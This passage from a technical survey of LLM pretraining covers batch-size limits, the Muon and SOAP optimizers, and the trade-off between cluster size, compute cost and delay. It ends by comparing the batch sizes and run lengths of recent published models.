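With the third learning rate in the table, the best batch schedule reached the same loss with about 15% less compute for dense models and 6% less for mixture-of-experts models. Li and colleagues mostly used a variant of Muon (described below). Their dense runs had an average batch of only 262,000 tokens, and in theory the gain shrinks as the batch grows. The observed gain was still clear at 1 million tokens, but it disappeared when they trained entirely in 16-bit arithmetic. Their theory also assumes constant noise, although McCandlish and colleagues had measured a large increase.

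*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* presents a theory in which noise rises as the parameters move away from their starting values, and this rise is the main reason to grow the batch. Its schedule saved far more steps than Merrill and colleagues' did. A 100-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.435 in 2,673 steps, compared with 3.461 in 30,518 steps for a fixed batch of 32 sequences and 3.514 in 1,908 steps for one of 512. All three runs used about the same amount of text. The model is tiny, and 32 sequences may have been too few for the settings used, so the elevenfold saving over that batch size is unlikely to carry over to large runs.

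Raising the batch size at the best time for a low loss may save few steps. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* favours a late switch to a larger batch and tests the timing on models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. For example, doubling the batch size for the last fifth of the training text would reduce the number of steps by only 10%.

### Raising the batch instead of lowering the learning rate

In 2018, Smith, Kindermans and Le, working on image classifiers, proposed increasing the batch size at the points where a developer would normally lower the learning rate. For small steps of plain gradient descent, the effect of noise depends mainly on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so doubling the batch size should have the same effect as halving the learning rate. Doubling the batch size also halves the number of remaining steps.

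Li and colleagues tested whether that ratio is all that matters. They trained a 600-million-parameter model with AdamW on 2.6 billion tokens in nine pairs of runs. In each pair, one run lowered the learning rate with the batch size fixed, and the other raised the batch size with the learning rate fixed, so that both had the same ratio at every step. Lowering the learning rate gave better results in all nine pairs, by 0.017 to 0.743.

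The largest gaps overstate the difference. Both runs in a pair had 10,000 steps and the same number of tokens, which forced the growing-batch run to use a low learning rate throughout, about a third of the peak for the cosine schedule. When the peak was already too low, the growing-batch run barely learned, which probably explains the gap of 0.743. At the two higher peak rates, the gaps were 0.017 to 0.051. Because the step counts were equal, the experiment also did not test the main benefit of the 2018 proposal, a shorter run. It shows that a developer using AdamW cannot treat the two changes as interchangeable.

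### How Muon updates a matrix

A different optimizer can make large batches more useful at every stage of training. LARS gave each layer its own learning rate, and LAMB applied the same idea to Adam for training BERT. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the direction of the update as well as its length.

Most of a Transformer's parameters sit in matrices, and so do their gradients. AdamW rescales each entry of a gradient matrix separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Like AdamW, it keeps a running sum of recent gradients, M. Any matrix can be written as

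M = U Σ Vᵀ

where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length one, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which give the strength of M in each direction. A few directions often dominate. Muon replaces all the singular values with 1 and uses O = UVᵀ as the update, so the weights move equally far in every direction.

Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon uses matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. It first scales M so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeats a calculation that changes each singular value s to

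3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

After five rounds, a singular value of 0.1 has gone through 0.34, 0.99, 0.71 and 1.11 to 0.71. The results do not settle at exactly 1, but most end up between about 0.7 and 1.3, which works well enough. The weights W then change by

W ← W − η (0.2 √n × O + λW)

where n is the longer side of the matrix and λ is the weight decay. The factor 0.2√n makes the typical change about as large as AdamW's, so developers can reuse similar settings. AdamW still updates the embeddings and a few other parameters.

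Muon suits large batches, plausibly because it amplifies directions in which the gradient is weak, where the signal is mostly lost in noise unless the batch is large. Muon's extra arithmetic per step also doesn't depend on batch size, so its share of the total computation falls as the batch grows.

### Muon and AdamW at thirteen batch sizes

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared the two optimizers by the time and number of chips each needed to reach the same loss. Essential AI trained 500-million-parameter models at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. It used 8 of Google's TPU v5p chips for batches below 1 million tokens and more for larger batches, up to 128. On both web text and Python code, Muon reached each target loss sooner with the same number of chips, or in the same time with fewer.

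Essential AI tested whether Muon's advantage over AdamW depends on batch size by dividing the tokens AdamW needed to reach a given loss by the tokens Muon needed. The models had 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, and each was trained on 50 billion tokens. The ratio stayed above 1 and did not shrink as batches grew. For loss targets reached early in training, it generally rose. Muon needed 10 to 15% fewer tokens overall. To reach a loss of 3.2, AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon at all three model sizes.

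These figures fit two explanations with different consequences for a large cluster. Muon could save the same share of tokens at every batch size, which would make it a better optimizer without raising the critical batch size (B_crit). Or it could need about as many tokens as AdamW with small batches and fewer with large ones, which would mean a higher B_crit. The table applies both explanations to the run with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, assuming a B_crit of 39 million tokens for AdamW. The speedup comes from raising the batch size from 4 to 32 million tokens on eight times as many GPUs.

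| Case | AdamW's tokens ÷ Muon's, 4-million batch | AdamW's tokens ÷ Muon's, 32-million batch | Speedup from eight times the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Muon saves 13% at every batch size | 1.15 | 1.15 | 4.8 |
| Muon doubles B_crit | 1.05 | 1.29 | 6.0 |

A rising ratio therefore indicates a higher limit. Essential AI's results clearly show a rising ratio only for the earlier targets. Near the end of training, the results are also consistent with a uniform saving.

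The batch size at which a run needs the fewest tokens was usually larger for Muon, but it does not fully show how well each optimizer uses large batches. On web text at a loss of 3.25, it was 3.5 million tokens for both optimizers, yet Muon's token use rose more slowly as the batch grew beyond that. Essential AI also warns that this measure is fragile, because a tiny change in a nearly flat curve can move its lowest point a long way.

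Two smaller studies report similar results. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that Muon beat AdamW at every batch size on a 320-million-parameter model, by a wider margin at large sizes. It also found that Muon's critical batch size was similar to or larger than AdamW's. *Muon* (2025) reports a rising token ratio, too. It estimates that Muon needs about half of AdamW's compute, a much larger saving than Essential AI's. The difference may reflect how well each study tuned AdamW.

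A comparison across studies hints that the optimizer may also affect how large a batch can be before loss rises. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) used a version of Muon that keeps the size of each weight matrix fixed. With 208 million parameters and 10.4 billion tokens, the best loss changed by at most 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by at most 0.004 at 2 million. In Bergsma and colleagues' AdamW runs on 12.1 billion tokens from the same dataset, the loss with 2-million-token batches was 0.029 above the best. The models and settings also differed, so the optimizer may not explain the whole gap.

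### Batches of up to 100 million tokens

The largest replication is from NVIDIA. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, Muon and SOAP on models of up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active for each token. SOAP rotates each gradient matrix into the directions along which recent gradients varied most, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. The models trained on subsets of 1 and 3 trillion tokens. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, Muon and SOAP kept their token efficiency, while AdamW's fell. Bergsma and colleagues' law predicts this decline, since it gives AdamW a B_crit of 33 to 55 million tokens for that much text. Because the gap opened at large batches, this result is better evidence than Essential AI's nearly constant ratio of a higher limit on useful batch size.

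SOAP needed changes before it worked at these batch sizes. The standard version updates its rotation only occasionally, and with large batches the rotation lagged behind the gradients and caused sudden jumps in the loss. Khona and colleagues removed the jumps by updating the rotation at every step and improving how SOAP estimates the directions. The improved SOAP did slightly better than Muon, but it needs much more memory.

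Both optimizers also complicate the division of work among GPUs. AdamW can update any slice of a matrix independently, but Muon and SOAP need the whole matrix, which no single GPU normally holds under sharded data parallelism. NVIDIA's solution assigns entire layers to different GPUs for the update. When tensor parallelism splits a matrix, the GPUs can each gather the whole matrix and do the full calculation, or they can divide the calculation and exchange partial results in every round. Unless developers can overlap this communication with other work, they lose some of the time that the larger batch saves.

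Khona and colleagues also explain why mixture-of-experts models might tolerate large batches. If a model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives about 3% of the batch, or 3 million tokens out of 100 million. The shared parameters, which process every token, still receive the full batch, so they would limit the useful batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed that the useful batch grows with sparsity, but by this argument it would do so only if the optimizer can handle very large batches in the shared parameters.

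Developers already train with batches this large. According to Li and colleagues' survey of published recipes, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 using a variant of Muon and a constant batch of 67 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro reached 94 million. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens in about 230,000 steps, whereas Llama 3.1 405B took 1.15 million steps on almost as many tokens. These figures don't measure how many extra tokens the larger batches required.

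Small details of an optimizer can also change the largest useful batch size. Schedule-Free AdamW replaces the falling learning rate with an average of the parameters. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), its loss worsened sharply at batches of 2 million tokens, while ordinary AdamW's did so at 4 million. Adding momentum inside the update removed the difference, much as momentum had extended the useful batch size in Shallue and colleagues' image experiments.

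Even when Muon reaches a lower pretraining loss, AdamW can give a better starting point for fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that which optimizer is better for this depends on how much text the model was pretrained on. The experiments used models with 30 to 600 million parameters and batches of about 1 million tokens.

### How few updates could be enough

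Muon and SOAP use only part of the information about how the loss curves. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) examines how many steps an optimizer would need if it used nearly all of that information. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian H, so it takes long steps where the loss curves gently and short ones where it curves sharply. This can fail in a neural network because the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The Gauss-Newton method removes this downward curvature by treating the model as linear near its current parameters and keeping only the part of the Hessian that comes from the loss function.

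Storing the matrix would be impossible even for a small language model, so Abreu and colleagues instead approximated the problem at each step with a linear model and a quadratic loss, and used Muon to minimize that loss. They then moved the real model towards the solution for as long as the real loss kept falling. They tested this on models of 45 and 150 million parameters, after briefly training each with AdamW.

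Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps with batches so large that enlarging them no longer saved steps. Under the same condition, SOAP took 292 steps, or 5.4 times as many. A version of Gauss-Newton that ignored how layers affect each other took 78 steps, so most of the gain does not require information about those interactions. The minimum number of steps, S_min, therefore depends strongly on the optimizer, and today's methods are well above the lowest value that researchers have reached.

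The 54-step run was still long because each step contained many inner Muon steps on the simplified problem, which had to run one after another. For the larger model, each inner step used 131,000 tokens, so a batch of 100 million tokens would take about 760 inner steps. Abreu and colleagues present the method as a target for less compute-intensive optimizers, which would have to find nearly the same update without the long inner sequence.

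## Choosing the cluster size and the length of the run

Better optimizers and batch schedules increase the largest useful batch size, but a developer still has to decide how close to that limit to go. Training with a larger batch on a larger cluster finishes sooner but uses more compute, so the choice depends on how much a day of delay costs.

### Putting a price on delay

Let x be the batch size divided by the critical batch size, B/B_crit. On the trade-off curve, a run needs D_min (1 + x) tokens and S_min (1 + 1/x) steps. Suppose the developer adds GPUs in proportion to the batch, so that every step takes the same time, and pays a fixed price per GPU-hour. Let K be the compute cost of D_min tokens, and V the cost of delay over the time that S_min steps take. The total cost is

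K (1 + x) + V (1 + 1/x)

The first part rises with the batch and the second falls. Setting the derivative, K − V/x², to zero gives the cheapest choice:

x = √(V/K)

The table works this out for an invented run in which D_min tokens cost $50 million of compute and S_min steps take 20 days.

| Cost of delay per day | Best B/B_crit | Duration | Compute cost | Cost of the cluster per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
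| $0.1 million | 0.2 | 120 days | $60 million | $0.5 million |
| $1 million | 0.63 | 52 days | $82 million | $1.6 million |
| $10 million | 2 | 30 days | $150 million | $5 million |

When delay becomes a hundred times as costly, the best cluster is ten times as large and the run takes a quarter of the time. In every row, the best x equals the daily cost of delay divided by the daily cost of the cluster. This follows from the formula, and a developer can use it to check a plan quickly. Kaplan and colleagues' advice to train at about the critical batch size is right if a day's delay costs as much as a day of the cluster. A developer who stops at a token overhead of 20% is implicitly assuming that a day's delay costs only a fifth as much as a day of the cluster.

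The best batch size grows only as the square root of B_crit, because a larger B_crit means a smaller S_min and so a smaller V. A developer who overestimates B_crit by a factor of four therefore chooses a batch twice the best size, which adds at most 12.5% to the combined cost of compute and delay. An error by a factor of ten can add up to 37%.

Falling MFU makes large clusters less attractive because it raises the compute bill and lengthens the run. Suppose each doubling of the cluster lowers MFU by 7%, a loss between those Fernandez and colleagues measured with and without tensor parallelism. The best batch then shrinks by about a fifth, from 0.63 to 0.51 times B_crit at $1 million a day and from 2 to 1.6 times at $10 million. If MFU fell in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of GPUs, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest for clusters short of bandwidth, the best batch would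 shrink by slightly more than half.

Many developers cannot choose the number of GPUs freely, because they own or have rented a particular cluster. Time and compute cost then rise and fall together, and the cost of delay no longer matters to the choice of batch. The best batch is the one that minimises

(1 + B/B_crit) / MFU

where a larger batch raises the top line through token overhead and the bottom line by giving each GPU more work per step.

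### Smaller models trained on more text

The calculation so far is for a fixed model. But models of different sizes can reach the same loss, and the amount of training text each needs to do so affects B_crit. Bergsma and colleagues used their batch law to find which model sizes give the best combinations of training time and compute.

They assumed that training time is proportional to total compute divided by batch size. This is how pure data parallelism behaves, and it matched their own measurements, in which doubling the model doubled the time per step. If a model needs C_base units of compute to reach the target loss with small batches, and the developer is willing to spend C, the largest affordable batch is

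B = (C/C_base − 1) × B_crit

A developer can make this larger by training a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the smallest C_base and leaves the most compute for token overhead. The other way is to train a smaller model on more text, which raises C_base but also raises B_crit.

The table illustrates this with three models that reach the same loss. Its figures are calculated from Bergsma and colleagues' fitted exponents for loss and B_crit, and are relative to a model trained on 20.6 tokens per parameter, their optimum. The last two columns assume that all three models use the same batch size, twice the B_crit of the middle model.

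| Model size | Text with small batches | Compute with small batches | B_crit | Compute with the large batch | Steps with the large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 0.68 |

The half-size model needs 20% more compute than the middle one with small batches, but 7% less with the large batch, because its token overhead is then 134%, compared with 200% for the middle model. With the large batch, it also finishes 7% sooner on the same number of GPUs. The two models need the same compute when the batch size is about equal to the middle model's B_crit.

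Bergsma and colleagues saw the same pattern in real runs. With large batches, models with 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter gave better combinations of loss, compute and time than models with 610 million parameters trained on 20. The smaller models processed more tokens, about 21 billion compared with 12 billion for the larger ones, but used 24% less compute.

The result depends on how the cluster divides the work, because the models need different numbers of steps (last column). The largest model needs about two-thirds as many steps as the middle one and barely a third as many as the smallest. If a developer could split each step of the large model across enough GPUs to make it as fast as a step of the small one, only the number of steps would matter, and large models trained on little text would finish first, though they would still use more compute. Bergsma and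 colleagues call this an extreme case, because a Transformer has to compute its layers in order. Real clusters get only part of this speedup, because tensor parallelism speeds up a large model's steps only across GPUs joined by fast links. Joining more GPUs with such links shifts the balance somewhat towards larger models.

A developer who plans for 20 tokens per parameter and then trains at B_crit needs twice the minimum number of tokens to reach the intended loss, or 40 per parameter. If the run stops at 20, it reaches only the loss that a small-batch run would have reached at 10, and a smaller model would have reached that loss with less compute. Bergsma and colleagues conclude that training to exactly 20 tokens per parameter is never the best choice with very large batches. Their calculation covers models of 150 million to 2.1 billion parameters at a single target loss, so for larger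 models the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

### What limits the length of a run

Training on a small cluster for a very long time avoids both token overhead and communication losses. But even a developer with no urgent deadline can make the run too long, as Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) explain in *The longest training run*. Chips and training methods improve during the run, so a rival who starts later can overtake.

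Suppose a developer wants as much computing as possible by a deadline T for a fixed sum of money, and buys the hardware at time S. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

Waiting raises the first factor and reduces the second. The total is largest when the run length, T − S, equals 1/g, so the best length depends only on the rate of improvement, g.

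| What improves while the developer waits | Growth rate per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

If the developer can add new chips partway through, a growing budget is no longer a reason to wait, and the limit with all three kinds of improvement rises from 6.5 to 10.2 months. Sevilla and colleagues were least sure of the rate for methods, which they took from image classifiers. Epoch AI later updated the calculation for hardware and methods, with methods improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, and got a limit of 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2. The threefold rate is close to three other estimates listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), in which the compute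 needed for a given result halves every 6 to 8 months.

Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 of the largest language models released after 2020. At that rate it would reach the limit in May 2027, although the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, further growth must come from more or faster chips, which brings training closer to the limits on batch size and communication. If compute grows fivefold a year at 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of training text grows 2.2-fold, while Bergsma and colleagues' law implies that B_crit grows only 1.45-fold. At a constant token overhead, the number of steps then has to grow by about 54% a year, and longer runs have so far accommodated most of that increase.

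These limits are upper bounds, and most runs are much shorter. Effective compute falls slowly as the run gets shorter than the best length. With the updated growth rates, a three-month run that starts later and ends on the same day gives 67% as much effective compute as an 8.6-month run, while using the cluster for only about a third as long. In its analysis of data movement, Epoch AI says that runs rarely exceed six months, because hardware and software may become obsolete and no laboratory wants to release a model that is already outdated. According to a response quoted in the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late.

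The same growth rates give a rough minimum for the cost of delay. If methods and hardware together cut the cost of reproducing a model about fourfold a year, the cost falls by about 0.38% a day, or about $190,000 a day for the $50 million run. At that cost of delay, the best x would be 0.28, and the run would take 92 days and cost $64 million. Lost sales would add to the cost of delay and could be far larger. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives an outside estimate of almost $10 billion for Anthropic's spending on computing between July and September 2026. For a company of that size, a loss of $10 million a day would be less than a tenth of its spending on computing.

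Developers who rent GPUs have a different incentive. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer who needs only a small share of a cloud company's GPUs should wait as long as possible, then train very briefly on many of them. Their argument sets no minimum length for such a run, but in practice the trade-off curve does, because training takes at least S_min steps even with an infinitely large batch.

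Pretraining is also only part of the time between starting a project and releasing a model. Reflection pretrained its Beam model in about three weeks on 6,144 GPUs, then ran reinforcement learning for about four weeks on roughly 10,500, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Halving the pretraining time would have brought the release forward by perhaps eleven days, much less than half of the whole schedule.

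### Other uses for the GPUs and the price of text

For a company that owns its cluster, the true cost of a GPU-hour is its opportunity cost, meaning the other work the GPU could have done. Suppose the company has two models to train, and measure time in units of how long S_min steps take. If each model trains on the full cluster at a batch size of B_crit, the first finishes after 2 units and the second after 4. If they run side by side, each with half the GPUs and half the batch, both finish after 3. The average wait is the same, but the cluster is free a quarter sooner. If the batch on the full cluster is instead 0.2 times B_crit, the models finish after 6 and 12 units in sequence, or both after 11 side by side. Running them in sequence then shortens the average wait from 11 units to 9 and occupies the cluster for only one unit longer.

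A company therefore does better to split its cluster if it needs many results, and to keep it together if it urgently needs a single model. Developers usually run many small experiments. Reflection tested each proposed change to Beam's recipe on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and counted a difference in compute efficiency as real only if it exceeded 5%. A developer would learn more about a batch size from a few such tests than from any published law, and the tests would use far less compute than training the final model on 20% more text than necessary.

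During Beam's pretraining, Reflection also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. It gave the run only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack. The other eight handled lower-priority work and could replace machines that failed.

Extra text may cost more than the compute needed to train on it. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were distinct. On average, it used each code token 2.3 times and each science and mathematics token 2.1 times. A 20% token overhead on a run this long means nearly 5 trillion more tokens, and the model probably learns less from them if they are further repeats. New text can be expensive too. For Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model from the American start-up Arcee AI, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

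If obtaining an extra token and training on it costs p times as much as the training compute alone, the best x becomes √(V/(pK)). If buying or generating the text doubles the cost, p is 2. In the example with a delay cost of $10 million a day, the best batch size then falls from 2 to 1.4 times B_crit, and the run takes 34 days instead of 30.

Scarce text also complicates small-scale tests of batch size. A small model trained briefly may see only fresh text, in which case the test won't show the harm from repetition. Reflection avoided this by shrinking the available data in proportion to the length of each run, so that a small model repeated its sources about as often as the final one would.

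### What developers have chosen

Three recent runs show how much cluster size and run length can differ. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the figures for Trinity Large, and The Decoder reports the company's figure of 33 days. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published ones.

| Run | GPUs | Days | Tokens | Largest batch (tokens) | Steps | Tokens per GPU per step | MFU |
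|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 74* | 15.6 trillion | 16 million | 1.15 million* | 1,000* | 41% |
| Trinity Large, 2026 | 2,048 B300s | 33 | 17 trillion | 134 million | 139,000* | 65,500* | 10%* |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 21.9 | 23.8 trillion | 50 million* | 473,000* | 8,200* | 21% |

The MFU figures are not quite comparable, because Trinity Large's 10% covers all 33 days, including any interruptions, while Beam's 21% covers only steady training. Over its whole 21.9-day run, Beam achieved about 13%. Both models are sparse and were trained on much faster chips than those Meta used. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so its GPUs do little arithmetic for the amount of data they exchange.

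Trinity Large's steps took about 20 seconds on average. With the same batch on eight times as many GPUs, each GPU would still have had as many tokens per step as each of Beam's GPUs, and the run would have taken about four days if MFU had stayed the same. The supply of GPUs and money probably set the length of the run, since the batch limit would have allowed a shorter one. Sirovatka and colleagues mention limited time and compute, and the B300s were brand new. The project cost about $20 million, roughly half of the venture capital Arcee had raised.

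Arcee raised Trinity Large's batch from 101 to 134 million tokens after 4.9 trillion tokens, to improve throughput on the same GPUs. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on B_crit. Bergsma and colleagues' law implies that the larger batch needs 15% more text to reach the same loss, while the steeper trend in Zhang and colleagues' converted results implies 8% more. Each GPU would have had to process text faster by at least that much to make up for the extra text. Arcee also doubled the batches of two smaller models to make better use of the hardware when it moved Trinity Nano from 256 to 512 GPUs and Trinity Mini from 64 to 512.

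Beam lost more time to interruptions than a different batch size could have saved. It restarted 103 times. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first step, and training then needed another 34 minutes to return to 90% of full speed. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that Reflection kept. After a set of repairs, that share was 92.3% for the last fifth of the run. If it had been that high throughout, the run would have taken about 18 days. Adding 20% more GPUs would have saved about as much time, but at a higher cost.

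Smaller developers can gain even more this way. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a run of about 23 days on up to 512 A100s, with an average MFU of 21% and a peak of 31%. At the peak rate throughout, the run would have needed about 159,000 GPU-hours instead of 235,000. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a cluster of 192 H100s that was used much more efficiently, with batches of 12.6 million tokens. Each GPU processed 65,500 tokens per step and did about 585 TFLOP/s of useful work, nearly 50% more than Meta's H100s. Part of that advantage came from 8-bit arithmetic.

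### How close the batches come to the limit

The next table compares the largest batch in each of six runs with two estimates of B_crit. The lower estimate comes from Bergsma and colleagues' D^0.46 law, and the higher one comes from the D^0.62 trend in Zhang and colleagues' results. The figures for the two DeepSeek models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Run | Main optimizer | Tokens | Largest batch (tokens) | B/B_crit, D^0.46 law | B/B_crit, D^0.62 trend |
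|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | AdamW | 15.6 trillion | 16 million | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Beam | AdamC, a variant of AdamW | 23.8 trillion | 50 million | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Muon | 45 trillion | 101 million | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Muon | 33 trillion | 94 million | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2 | Muon variant | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Trinity Large | Muon | 17 trillion | 134 million | 1.07 | 0.41 |

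On the trade-off curve, each ratio also equals the token overhead, the fraction of extra text needed beyond the minimum. Taken literally, the D^0.46 law implies that Trinity Large needed about twice the minimum text and Llama 3.1 405B only 14% more than the minimum. The true overheads could easily be a third of these or less. Both estimates extrapolate from small-model fits to at least 100 times as much text as the fits covered. Counting only Beam's 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and not repeats, raises its ratio under the D^0.46 law from 0.34 to 0.45.

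Both estimates also come from runs with Adam or AdamW, so they may not hold for other optimizers. Khona and colleagues found that Muon stays efficient at batch sizes where AdamW does not, so the real overhead of the four Muon runs in the table is probably lower than the law predicts. Developers also seem to believe that Muon allows larger batches, since the Muon runs have the highest ratios and Sirovatka and colleagues cite its larger critical batch size as a reason for choosing it.

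Switching a very large dense model to Muon would add computation to each training step. *Dion* (2025) estimates that an H100 would need about a second to do Muon's five rounds of matrix multiplication for one matrix of the size found in Llama 3.1 405B. A training step on Meta's cluster took about six seconds, and each GPU's layers contained many such matrices. Unless the GPUs shared this work instead of repeating it, the updates would have taken longer than the rest of the step.

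Meta probably had no more than 16,384 GPUs to devote to the run, so a larger batch would have helped mainly by raising MFU. If Meta had been free to buy GPUs in proportion to the batch, then by the rule for the best x, its ratio of 0.14 would mean that it valued a day's delay at about a seventh of the daily cost of its cluster. That is hard to believe of a company racing its competitors. Trinity Large's high ratio does not show that Arcee was in an unusual hurry, since Arcee used the large batch to keep a small cluster busy.

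For the largest closed models, we have only outside estimates of total compute, such as nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, and these do not show how long the runs lasted. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent, 10²⁷ FLOP would take 145 days on 200,000 H100-equivalents and 29 days on a million. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A developer who needed 145 days could expect the capacity of the largest data center to grow by about 60% before the run ended.
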